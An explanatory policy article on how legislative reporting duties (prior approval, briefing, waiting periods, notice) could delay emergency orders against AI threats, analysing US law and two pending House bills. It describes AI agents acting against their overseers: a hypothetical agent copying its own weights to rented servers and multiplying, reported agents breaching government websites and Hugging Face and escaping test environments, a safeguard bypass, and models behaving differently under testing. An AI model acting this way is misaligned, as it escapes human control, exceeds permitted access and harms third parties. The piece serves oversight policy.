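# Reporting to legislatures and the speed of emergency response to AI threats

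## Who detects an AI threat, who can act, and who must be told

Laws in many countries require public bodies to report to the legislature. Some reports are annual, some follow a particular decision, and a few must reach lawmakers before the body may act. The timing hardly matters for routine business, but in an emergency, having to brief lawmakers first can delay the response. Governments have faced this problem in wars and bank rescues. They now face it with artificial intelligence (AI), where some systems have broken into computers that their developers never meant them to access.

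The response to an AI threat starts when the developer, an outside evaluator who tests or tracks AI systems, or the victim notices that a system is doing something dangerous. They report it to an oversight body, a public agency, office or expert council whose job is to watch AI systems for danger. An official with the legal power to do so then issues an emergency order, a binding government instruction to restrict, suspend or shut down an AI system at once. Laws differ on whether legislators hear about the threat before or after the order.

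### An agent that copies itself

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer sees large files leaving the company's network late on a Friday in August, while the legislature is in recess. An agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, is sending them. By 11 p.m. she knows that the agent has copied its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to servers it rented from a hosting company, and that two copies are already running there.

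The developer can switch off the original but has no power over the hosting company's machines, and the copies are renting more of them. The engineer calls the duty officer at the oversight body, whose experts conclude by 1 a.m. that this is a loss of control, meaning that an AI system is acting outside the control of its developer and operators. Under this country's law, only a minister can order hosting companies to shut the copies down. The minister is awake and has the experts' finding, but the chair of the parliamentary committee for technology is on an overnight flight.

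The story is more plausible than it may sound. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a scenario for the US government in which a developer's safety staff fear that their AI system will soon hack its way out and copy itself to a remote data center. The worried employees don't know whom in government to call, so the paper recommends a hotline with trained staff. The real episodes of 2026 described below were milder, and no agent copied itself in any of them.

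### Where the time has gone so far

In practice the first link has been the slow one. An OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language article that draws on the Associated Press. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on September 10. The company itself had learned of the matter only in August, if CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* describes the same episode, as seems likely. So at least ten weeks passed before the government concerned knew anything, and no legislature had any part in the delay. (OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records.)

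Outsiders sometimes detect a threat that the developer has missed. OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' use of the internet since July, when some of them breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Yet Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, was the one to find signs of a crude and unsuccessful hack, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on the website of the US Department of Education's civil rights office. Transluce worked partly from data on the open web, which it then brought to OpenAI's attention, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

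These delays fit a diagnosis that researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, made a year earlier. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. Detection rests mostly on developers' own tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Escalation lacks clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the invented case, the experts need two hours to agree on what they are looking at. Without a threshold they might need two days, and until they agreed, a minister with full legal power would have nothing to act on.

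Once an official decides to act, an AI model can be shut down quickly if the developer is still able to turn it off and chooses to comply. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received a letter from the US Commerce Department demanding that it suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was offline within hours, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic cut off both models for every customer, foreign or not. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, so this was not a case of lost control.

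### Two duties to report

Public discussion of "AI reporting" tends to confuse two duties that have little in common. Developers must tell the government about dangerous events by submitting incident reports, and the government must tell the legislature what it has learned or done.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending bill, sets separate reporting duties for developers and the government. A developer would have 15 days to report an incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress upon issuing an order. Proposals from outside government usually separate these duties too. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington security policy think tank CNAS, calls for stronger information flows from developers to government and, separately, for regular reports to Congress from a working group of several agencies.

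A developer's incident report starts the emergency response, so a tighter deadline for it makes the response faster. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require developers to report incidents within 24 hours of discovering them, and a government agency could then coordinate emergency containment. A government's report to the legislature lets elected politicians judge what the executive is doing, but it does not start the response. A tight deadline for this report can slow the response if officials must meet it before they act. Only the government's duty to report to the legislature, therefore, affects whether it has to wait for lawmakers.

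### Bodies that advise and bodies that order

Many of the public bodies that understand AI systems best cannot order anyone to do anything. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates advanced models, depends on what developers choose to share. CNAS expects such voluntary arrangements to prove insufficient as companies come to have more to lose from openness. The European Union's scientific panel also provides expert advice. It is a technical council, an oversight body of several experts who advise or decide together.

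The power to order emergency action usually belongs to a minister or department head. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another pending US House bill, would for example require the Secretary of Commerce to consult an Under Secretary for AI security before ordering a suspension, but not to obtain that officer's agreement.

This division matters for speed because an adviser's duty to brief legislators delays a response only if someone else is waiting for the adviser. In the invented case, suppose the law requires the oversight body's experts to brief the parliamentary committee on any loss of control. The minister already has their finding at 1 a.m. and can sign the order at 1:15, whether the experts brief the committee later that morning or on Monday.

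With one rule changed, the experts may not release a finding until they have briefed the committee, and the minister may not act without a finding. Together, these rules delay the order until the committee chair's plane lands, though neither seems likely to delay the minister on its own. The second even seems sensible, since few people want ministers shutting down computers on a hunch.

Even when the law lets a minister act at once, they may wait until experts have settled the matter with parliament, because a mistaken order is easier to defend when others share responsibility for it. It is hard to know how often this happens, since officials seldom record why they waited. The actual delay may therefore be longer than the statute requires.

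### What legislators can do with what they learn

Reporting to a legislature is more than a courtesy because lawmakers can do a fair amount with the information, though some actions take much longer than others.

The quickest thing legislators can do is ask questions. In August 2026, 51 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives signed two letters that pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. The members also called for hearings, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. Letters like these publicise a problem even when the answers are thin, but the Democrats were then in the minority and could not compel a reply. The November elections changed that by giving the party majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame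 and colleagues, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's statement that somebody would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing", along with many other promises of investigations.

A legislature's other powers affect the government more than the companies. A legislature that dislikes how an agency used its authority can cut the agency's budget, though budgets are set yearly. It can also amend the law to narrow that authority, or to widen it if the agency proved too weak, but this often takes months. Some laws also let it cancel a particular measure by a vote. Only cancellation undoes the emergency order itself, and legislators must know the order exists before they can cancel it.

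All of them rest on the idea of accountability, which here means having to give reasons to someone who can impose consequences. An official who explains her decisions only to people with no power over her is not accountable, and neither is one whom a legislature can punish but who never has to explain herself.

The June order against Anthropic shows how the reasons for an emergency measure can go unreported. Greenberg Traurig records Anthropic's complaint that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Six days after the order, with the models offline, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to demand its legal justification, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a business technology website and not the strongest of sources. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, dates the company's announcement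 that the government had relaxed the controls to June 30. If both accounts are right, the letter went out a third of the way through the period the controls were in force. Nothing suggests that an earlier explanation to Congress would have changed the outcome, but it would have given lawmakers something to object to while the order was still new.

### Information that loses value by the hour

Much of what an oversight body learns loses little value within a week. A finding that a hiring model rates older applicants unfairly is one example. Other information is time-critical, meaning that its value for preventing harm falls by the hour.

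The agent that copies itself is a clear example, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the number of copies doubles every six hours, starting from the two that the engineer found at 11 p.m. After $t$ hours there are

$$n(t) = 2 \cdot 2^{t/6}$$

copies. Suppose also that an emergency order lets investigators find and shut down any given copy with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. A single missed copy can start the process again, so the order succeeds only if it catches every one of them, and the chance of that is $0.95^{\,n(t)}$.

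| Hours after discovery | Copies running | Chance of catching them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 90% |
| 6 | 4 | 81% |
| 12 | 8 | 66% |
| 18 | 16 | 44% |
| 24 | 32 | 19% |

All the numbers are invented and open to dispute. Copies with the same hosting company would probably go down together, which would make the decline gentler. If the agent hides, 95% is far too optimistic. The formula gives more than 1,600 copies by 9 a.m. on Monday, but money or free servers might well run out before then. Under most of these changes, the conclusion still holds: as long as the copies multiply and no search is perfect, the same order, based on the same evidence, achieves less the later it comes. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

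The chance to respond does not shrink this quickly in every AI emergency. The flaw in Fable 5's safeguards gave people a way to misuse a model that its developer could still switch off, so a day's delay would have mattered to the extent that somebody used the day to do damage. A legislature that writes one reporting rule for all AI threats has to choose how fast reports must arrive without knowing which kind of threat will occur.

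In the hypothetical case, it is now just after 1 a.m. The minister has a finding, a draft order and a legal duty to inform the legislature, and the committee chair will land in seven hours. Must the minister inform the legislature before issuing the order?

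## Approval, briefing, waiting, notice and periodic reports

Only some of the five duties that the law may impose require the minister to inform the legislature before acting. The duties also differ in how long they could delay an order in the worst case.

Under a prior approval rule, a public body cannot act until the legislature, or another body named in the law, consents. Consent may never come, so the delay has no upper limit. In the hypothetical case, the minister would need a vote from a legislature that is in recess.

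Prior briefing requires officials to inform or consult legislators before acting, but gives the legislators no veto. The briefing may take only ten minutes, but it can't begin until a legislator is available, so officials may have to wait if the committee chair is on a flight.

A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass between notifying the legislature and the measure taking effect. It ordinarily delays a measure longer than a briefing does, since the period may be sixty days and a briefing can be a phone call. It ranks below a briefing only because the period ends even if no legislator reads the notice.

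The last two duties do not delay a response. Notice lets officials act first and then tell legislators within a stated time, as the War Powers Resolution does for deployments of American troops. A periodic report is a regular summary that is not tied to any single event.

| Duty | Who can stop the measure | What happens if legislators stay silent | Usual result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Whoever must consent | The measure fails | The measure has no legal force |
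| Prior briefing | Nobody, once the briefing is over | Officials may go ahead | A court may set the measure aside if the briefing was a condition of acting |
| Waiting period | The legislature, usually by passing a law | The measure takes effect when the time is up | The measure is not yet in force |
| Notice after action | The legislature, but only once the measure has begun | The measure continues | The measure usually stands, and officials face criticism |
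| Periodic report | Nobody, through the report itself | Nothing changes | Officials face criticism |

The last column is a rough guide, because a statute can attach a heavier or lighter penalty to any of these duties. For instance, a law might automatically end an emergency order if the notice is late. Legislators can rarely enforce the duty in court. Congress has sometimes authorized its members or one of its houses to sue the executive, but these plaintiffs must still show a concrete injury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026).

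The length of a waiting period depends a good deal on its wording. Congress can count calendar days or only days in session, and people sometimes disagree about whether the first day counts. A wait of three session days that began in an August recess could last until September. Congress could also count in hours, but the Congressional Research Service finds that in practice Congress counts in days.

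Some laws make the wait more flexible. A 2017 American law on Russia sanctions sets a default wait of 30 days, then extends it if Congress passes a resolution against the measure, so that the President has time to sign or veto the resolution. Other laws let Congress end the wait early by voting to approve the measure. A law can also allow a temporary version of the measure during the wait. For example, the President may, in some circumstances, withhold money while Congress considers a proposal to cancel the spending. An AI law could similarly let a minister immediately suspend a system for a few days and require a wait only for a longer suspension.

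### Why American law moved from vetoes to waiting

Starting in 1932, Congress wrote legislative vetoes into hundreds of statutes. For about half a century, these clauses let one or both houses, or even a single committee, cancel an executive decision without passing a new law.

Deportation cases show why Congress preferred vetoing executive decisions to approving each one. A 1948 law required both houses to approve every decision by the Attorney General to let a deportable person stay. According to the Supreme Court's account in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the House Judiciary Committee found this unworkable within a year because there were thousands of cases. In 1952 Congress changed the law so that the Attorney General's decision would stand unless one house voted against it.

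In June 1974, an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, and the government reported the suspension to Congress. A year and a half later, days before its deadline to act, the House voted to overturn the suspensions of Chadha and five others. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, and they passed it without debate or a recorded vote.

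The Supreme Court held the veto unconstitutional. The vote had changed Chadha's legal rights, which made it legislation, and the US Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the President. Justice White suggested in dissent that when neither house objects, Congress has in effect approved. The majority replied that Congress could not make law "by mere silence."

The Court left Congress free to require reports from the executive, and to require the executive to report and then wait before acting. The justices cited an older law that kept new rules for the federal courts from taking effect until Congress had had them for a full session. During a similar waiting period in 1973, Congress held up proposed rules of evidence, which it eventually revised.

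Waiting periods became more important because it had become harder for Congress to cancel a measure. Congress now has to pass a law, which the President can veto and usually will if his own officials took the measure. Overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Even a popular resolution takes time to pass, and a waiting period gives Congress that time before the measure starts.

Report-and-wait clauses suit emergencies less well than the one-house veto they replaced. A one-house veto could undo a decision already in force, so action didn't have to wait while the chamber decided whether to object. A report-and-wait clause gives Congress time to object by delaying every measure it covers, including those nobody opposes.

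Congress kept enacting legislative vetoes after the ruling. One survey that the Congressional Research Service cites counted nearly 1,000 new ones by the end of 2013, although the figure seems to include budget clauses that Congress re-enacts every year. No court would enforce them, but agencies may comply anyway because the committees that want to be asked for approval also control their funding. An official who knows this might wait for committee approval that the law cannot require.

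### How the Congressional Review Act works

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 applies the report-and-wait approach to federal regulations. The Act, which appears in the United States Code as *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2016), combines several of the duties above.

Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send a report to each house of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The report contains a copy of the rule, a short description and the proposed starting date. An ordinary rule can then take effect as soon as other laws allow.

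A major rule cannot take effect until at least 60 days after Congress receives the report or the rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, whichever is later. A rule is major if the White House's regulatory office finds it likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, raise prices sharply, or significantly harm things like competition, jobs or innovation. A rule that took a leading AI model off the market could well count as major.

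Members of Congress can use the 60 days to seek a joint resolution of disapproval. In the Senate, the act lets 30 senators remove the resolution from a committee that has held it for 20 days without reporting it, and limits floor debate to ten hours. A presidential veto can lengthen the wait while Congress considers an override. If either house rejects the resolution, the wait ends early.

If neither house acts, the rule takes effect, but courts and agencies may not infer Congress's intent from its inaction. An agency could not defend a controversial rule by arguing that Congress had seen it and raised no objection.

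If a resolution succeeds, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, even if people had been obeying it for weeks. The agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. For an agency dealing with a fast-moving danger, this ban may matter more than the wait, since a rule written in a hurry is likely to need a second version.

The act has two exceptions for urgent cases. Under one, section 801(c), the President can lift the 60-day wait by finding in an executive order that the rule is necessary because of "an imminent threat to health or safety or other emergency." The other permitted grounds are criminal law enforcement, national security and trade agreements. The President must notify Congress in writing. The order lifts only the wait, so the agency must still submit its report before the rule takes effect.

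Section 808 goes further by letting an agency choose a rule's starting date itself if it finds "good cause" to think that the usual public consultation is impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The agency must include the finding and brief reasons in the rule. According to a GAO notice, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used this exception to immediately lift a requirement for tests before flights.

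In an opinion on Education Department waivers, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2023), GAO concluded that section 808 let the department skip the usual delay but that it still had to send the measure to Congress. Read literally, section 808 might seem to remove the report too, because it applies "notwithstanding section 801", which contains the duty to report. On GAO's reading, an agency with good cause can skip the 60-day wait and has to do little more than send Congress a document.

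Agencies have ignored even that duty with little immediate consequence. In February 2021 the CDC published an order requiring masks on planes, trains and buses but sent Congress no report. More than ten months later, GAO concluded in *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2021) that the order was a rule covered by the act.

In theory, a rule does not take effect until it is reported, but the act also provides that no "omission" under it "shall be subject to judicial review," so a company would have difficulty using a failure to report as a defense. A decade after the act passed, it was still unresolved whether courts could penalize such a failure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking*.

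Congress has found a partial remedy for unreported rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2019) explains that when GAO decides an unreported measure is a rule, Congress treats the rule as submitted once GAO's opinion is published in the Congressional Record. Members can then use the fast procedure to try to overturn it.

### Would the act cover an order to one AI company?

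The act probably does not cover an emergency order that names one developer, which could fall outside it on either of two grounds. The act covers rules, and American administrative law distinguishes rules from orders, which decide particular matters. The act also excludes "any rule of particular applicability," meaning one aimed at specific parties.

In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2025), GAO concluded that three Environmental Protection Agency notices granting waivers under the Clean Air Act were orders, and so were not rules under the Congressional Review Act. The CDC's mask requirement, by contrast, applied to everybody who used public transport. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which concerned one company and two models, looks much closer to the waivers.

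The minister's order in the hypothetical case would be harder to classify under American law. If the minister tells one named hosting company to shut down two copies, that is probably an order. If nobody knows where the copies have gone and the minister instructs every hosting company in the country to search its machines, the instruction resembles the mask requirement. The 60-day wait could therefore be more likely to apply if an agent spreads widely, which is when waiting would do the most harm. The good-cause exception would presumably remove the wait, but officials would have to know about it at 1 a.m. and write their reasons into the text. GAO's views on such questions are opinions, so government lawyers would need to check each measure themselves.

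### Hard cases

The five definitions look tidy until somebody tries to comply with them in a hurry.

Suppose the minister reaches the committee chair by phone two minutes before signing. If the law only requires the minister to inform legislators, the call is a prior briefing, though an extremely short one. If the law requires consultation, the chair must have a real chance to answer and the minister must be willing to listen. The call can't satisfy a waiting period, because no fixed time passes. It also wouldn't satisfy a clause like the one in the Congressional Review Act, which requires a copy of the measure.

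A briefing can also be too vague to tell the listener anything. A chair who hears that the government is "monitoring a technical matter" can't object to a shutdown order, because the minister hasn't mentioned one. Laws can guard against this by listing what a report must contain, as American reporting clauses typically do, according to the Congressional Research Service. A reasonable test is whether the listener could afterwards explain what officials intend to do and why.

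A short briefing can pass that test. At 1 a.m. the minister may know only that an agent has copied itself at least twice and that an order to the hosting company will follow, but that is enough information for someone to object to the order.

Clear information does not help a legislature if its members pass it on badly. A year before the House voted on Chadha's case, a member asked whether a similar resolution contradicted any decision by the Attorney General, and its sponsor said it did not. The Supreme Court later called this exchange an "obfuscation" of the effect of such a veto.

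Notice sent at the same moment as the order is harder to classify. If the hosting company must obey at once, legislators have no time to respond before the measure takes effect, so the duty amounts to notice after action with the shortest possible deadline. If the order goes out at 1 a.m. and the company has until 6 a.m. to comply, the notice arrives five hours before the measure takes effect. It could then satisfy a law that requires a report before the measure takes effect, but not one that requires a briefing before the minister signs.

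A secret briefing satisfies a duty to inform, and American covert-action law relies on such briefings. But legislators who may object only in private lose much of their power, since they can't question the minister in an open hearing or raise the matter with voters. It would be wrong to treat their public silence as consent when the law requires that silence. Secrecy can also add to the delay, because fewer people are cleared to be briefed and all of them may be travelling.

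The last case involves no legislators. A law might bar anyone from acting on a technical council's advice until the council has published it. This duty resembles prior briefing because the council can't formally forbid anything. But if the council has no deadline, it can block an order by failing to publish, so the duty works like prior approval.

A US federal appeals court ruled a similar arrangement unconstitutional in 1994. After the Supreme Court struck down a review board's veto over Washington's airports, Congress gave the board the power to make recommendations instead. If the airports' directors rejected a recommendation, they had to report to Congress and wait up to 60 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appeals court ruled against this largely because the board's choice could delay the directors' plans and the directors could not override it.

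Two other appeals courts accepted a delay in government contracting, relying on its limited length and the agency's power to override it. When a losing bidder protests, work on the contract generally stops while the Comptroller General reviews the case, which can now take up to 100 days. The Comptroller General can only recommend a result, and the agency may go ahead during the review if compelling circumstances require it.

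These rulings concern bodies that answer to Congress, so they wouldn't decide a case about an expert council inside the executive. They do suggest how to keep such a council from accidentally gaining a veto. A duty to publish within a few hours, combined with an override for the minister, would let the council influence an order but not stop it by doing nothing.

### What has to wait

How much a reporting duty slows a response depends less on what the duty is called than on whether officials must fulfil it before they act. Officials can often work on an order while they brief the legislature, even where the law requires the briefing to finish first.

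Suppose officials need $p$ hours to prepare an order once the experts have reached their finding, and $d$ hours to meet their duty to legislators. If the law requires only notice after action, officials can issue the order after $p$ hours. If they must meet the duty before issuing the order but can start on it immediately, they can issue the order after $\max(p, d)$ hours, whichever is longer. If they can't start on the duty until the order is final, they can issue it after $p + d$ hours.

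If drafting takes three hours and briefing takes two, the three arrangements take three, three and five hours in total. The prior briefing in the second arrangement adds no time, because officials brief legislators while the lawyers are still writing. The Congressional Review Act creates the third arrangement for the rules it covers, since an agency can't send Congress a copy of a text it hasn't finished. A law that let officials brief legislators on the danger before the lawyers settled the order's exact wording would avoid much of that delay.

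This only helps while there is work left to do in parallel. In the hypothetical case, the minister's draft is already written. If the briefing must come first and only the chair can receive it, nearly all of the seven hours until the plane lands are delay. The AI Kill Switch Act would avoid this because its duty to report to Congress starts only when the order is issued. Under a similar law, the minister could sign at once and leave a message for the chair to hear on landing.

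## What American bills and state laws require

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that gives officials emergency powers specifically over AI. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without such a law. Two House bills from July 2026 would create such powers, and under both, legislators would learn of an emergency order only after an official issued it.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The bills set different conditions for an order, and the FRONTIER Act specifies far more precisely what Congress receives and when.

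### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the version now before the US House of Representatives, covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The Secretary may suspend or restrict a developer's work on such a model, or the model's use, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines this as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending," so the Secretary can act before anyone is hurt.

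The definition of a catastrophe requires a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone build a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

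In the hypothetical case, a finding of loss of control would therefore not be enough. An agent that copies itself to rented servers is plainly evading its developer, but at 1 a.m. it may be unclear whether the agent threatens 50 people or will only run up a large hosting bill.

For a full finding, the Secretary must also set out the facts and the main reasons in writing. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using those methods must come first.

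The bill lets the Secretary skip most of these requirements at first by issuing a provisional order. The order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists, and the Secretary can issue it before the finding and the technical assessment. The Secretary must still consult the Under Secretary for AI security first.

The bill entitles only the developer, not legislators, to advance notice of a provisional order. Before issuing one, the Secretary must give the company notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. An emergency exception lifts this duty when the danger is too close to allow time for these steps. In that case, the Secretary must explain the decision in writing and serve the explanation with the order, which takes effect on service.

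Writing the order could take longer than anything the bill requires for Congress. The order must name the developer and the models, describe the dangerous conduct "with reasonable particularity," list the restrictions, set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the order. It must also describe any corrective step the developer could take to remove the danger. Officials could prepare much of this text in advance, though probably not the description of the dangerous conduct.

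### How long an order lasts

Section 8 has two lapse clauses, which end an emergency measure on a set date unless someone renews or replaces it. A provisional order ends after at most 45 days, and a final order, which requires the full written finding, ends after 90 days.

The provisional order can end before 45 days if the developer asks for a hearing. The developer has 10 days after service to apply, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The order ends seven days after that decision or 45 days after service, whichever comes first. If the developer applies on day 1, the order could end by day 38. If it applies on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order.

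Without renewal, a restriction can last at most $45 + 90 = 135$ days. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but must make a new finding each time based on current facts. Congress has no vote on renewals. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed.

The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final order follows, except to hear certain constitutional claims. The Secretary need not publish provisional orders, only final ones. For up to 45 days, Congress may therefore be the only body outside the executive branch and the company with a right to see the government's reasons.

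### Three days to tell Congress

The Secretary must send those reasons within three days of issuing or renewing an order, along with a copy of the order, any technical assessment and, if the developer had no warning, the written explanation of why. If the minister in the hypothetical case signed an order under this bill at 1:15 on Saturday morning, the papers would be due on Tuesday. The August recess would not change the deadline, because the bill counts days without mentioning sessions, and a committee's staff can receive documents while its members are away.

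The Secretary of Commerce would have to send Congress a second notice within seven days after an order ends or a court changes it. At least twice a year, the Secretary would also have to report to Congress on every order, hearing and court case under section 8. Congress would thus receive notice of each order after Commerce had acted.

The bill sets no clear penalty for late notice. An order stays in force until it lapses, the Secretary rescinds it, or someone with authority to review it sets it aside. A missed deadline does not by itself trigger any of these. The bill also creates no fast procedure for Congress to overturn an order, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to cancel one.

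The notices would go to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber. The bill leaves out the intelligence, homeland security and armed services committees. It also leaves out the House Science Committee, although the House referred the bill to that committee as well as to Energy and Commerce.

The absence of the intelligence committees is odd, because the notices may include a classified annex and several of the listed dangers involve weapons or cyberattacks. Commerce could still brief them, but it wouldn't have to. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House would also depend on voluntary briefings, since neither bill would entitle it to see an order. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus's founders want it to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, drawing on members' contacts in industry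 and the intelligence community.

### The incidents that lead to no order

Congress would learn much less about dangers that the Secretary decided not to act on. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 72 hours to send the Under Secretary an incident report once it has good reason to believe that a serious event, such as a loss of control, has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

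The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a federal license. If the assessor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. Unlike the Secretary's three days to inform Congress, this period comes before the order, so an assessor who used all of it would delay the response by three days.

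Congress has no right to see any of these reports or referrals individually. Starting in January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The twice-yearly report describes how the Secretary has used the emergency power. It must cover orders, hearings and lawsuits, but need not mention referrals that led to no action.

If an assessor warns the Secretary about a model and the Secretary decides against an order, the committees might see nothing before the model does serious damage two months later. The bill equips legislators to question an order stopping a model, but leaves them poorly placed to question a decision not to issue one. For a law about catastrophes, this seems a larger gap than the three days.

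### One route for every federal actor

Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a developer's frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the clause as covering "any federal actor." A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue.

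This helps Congress, since an agency could not avoid the three-day notice by relying on an older statute with a weaker reporting rule. But it may slow the response, because an intelligence agency or the Pentagon would have to persuade Commerce to act if it spotted the danger first.

The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is all or a substantial part of the government's reason, so an agency with a different reason could claim that it doesn't apply. If it had been in force when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, lawyers could have disputed whether a way around one model's safeguards was an imminent catastrophic risk or a more ordinary security concern.

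Neither House bill fits the hypothetical case especially well, because the minister needs to give orders to a hosting company. A section 8 order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A company that unwittingly rented servers to a runaway agent doesn't seem to belong to any of these groups. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act go to the company that operates the AI system and offers it to others. An official might therefore be free to sign an order at 1:15 a.m. but have no power over the machines running the copies.

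### "Has occurred" and "upon"

The AI Kill Switch Act, as it stands before the US House of Representatives, has a different trigger. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine that a covered incident "has occurred." The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Neither can veto the order, but someone has to reach both of them first, even at night.

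Although the bill requires that a covered incident "has occurred", some incidents count before they do any damage. These include a loss of control and an AI system's interference with a lawful instruction to shut it down. For other dangers the government must wait for the harm itself, since unintended conduct of one covered kind must kill at least 10 people or do at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill's examples of lost control include a system that gains access to its own weights without permission. In the hypothetical case, the experts' finding at 1 a.m. would be enough to meet the requirement.

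The wording does not cover cases where the danger is clear but nothing has happened yet. If a developer's tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, Homeland Security would have no incident to act on.

The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this exclusion might have applied to a breach OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. An agent had breached Hugging Face, and the breach began during an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI had not released.

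The two triggers give different answers in four situations.

| Situation | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon | Order possible if the risk is imminent and large enough | No order, because no incident has occurred |
| An agent copies its weights to a rented server | Order possible only if it threatens mass injury or over $1 billion in damage | Order possible at once, though only to the system's operator |
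| An agent breaks into another company during an internal test | Order possible if the risk is large enough | Doubtful, because of the testing exclusion |
| An agent in ordinary use does $200 million in damage by mistake | No order unless far worse damage is likely | Order possible |

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to submit a report to Congress "upon" an order, covering the determination, each action ordered and the company concerned. The bill doesn't specify how many days the Secretary has to submit the report or which committee should receive it.

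A strict reader would take "upon" to mean at or very near the same moment, but an official in a hurry could take it to mean that the duty starts with the order and ends whenever the report is ready. The bill uses the same word for the company's duties, such as saving the model's weights, but requires the company to perform them "as soon as practicable." Lawyers could argue that the report to Congress is due sooner, because the sentence requiring it lacks that phrase, or that the sentence sets no deadline.

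Neither reading would delay the order, but Congress could wait weeks for an explanation while the order stays in force. That risk is greater than under the FRONTIER Act because the AI Kill Switch Act has no lapse clause. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request is denied, and the company can then turn only to a federal appeals court.

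### Other bills in Congress

Most of the other federal proposals try to stop a dangerous system before its release, so developers would do most of the waiting. The American AI Security Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before releasing them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would take up to 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Companies would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release.

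If the government misses its deadline, however, the company may release the model, so silence has the same effect as in a report-and-wait clause. The rule protects developers from a slow agency. But if several models arrived in the same month and the NSA fell behind, one of them could reach the public without a complete review.

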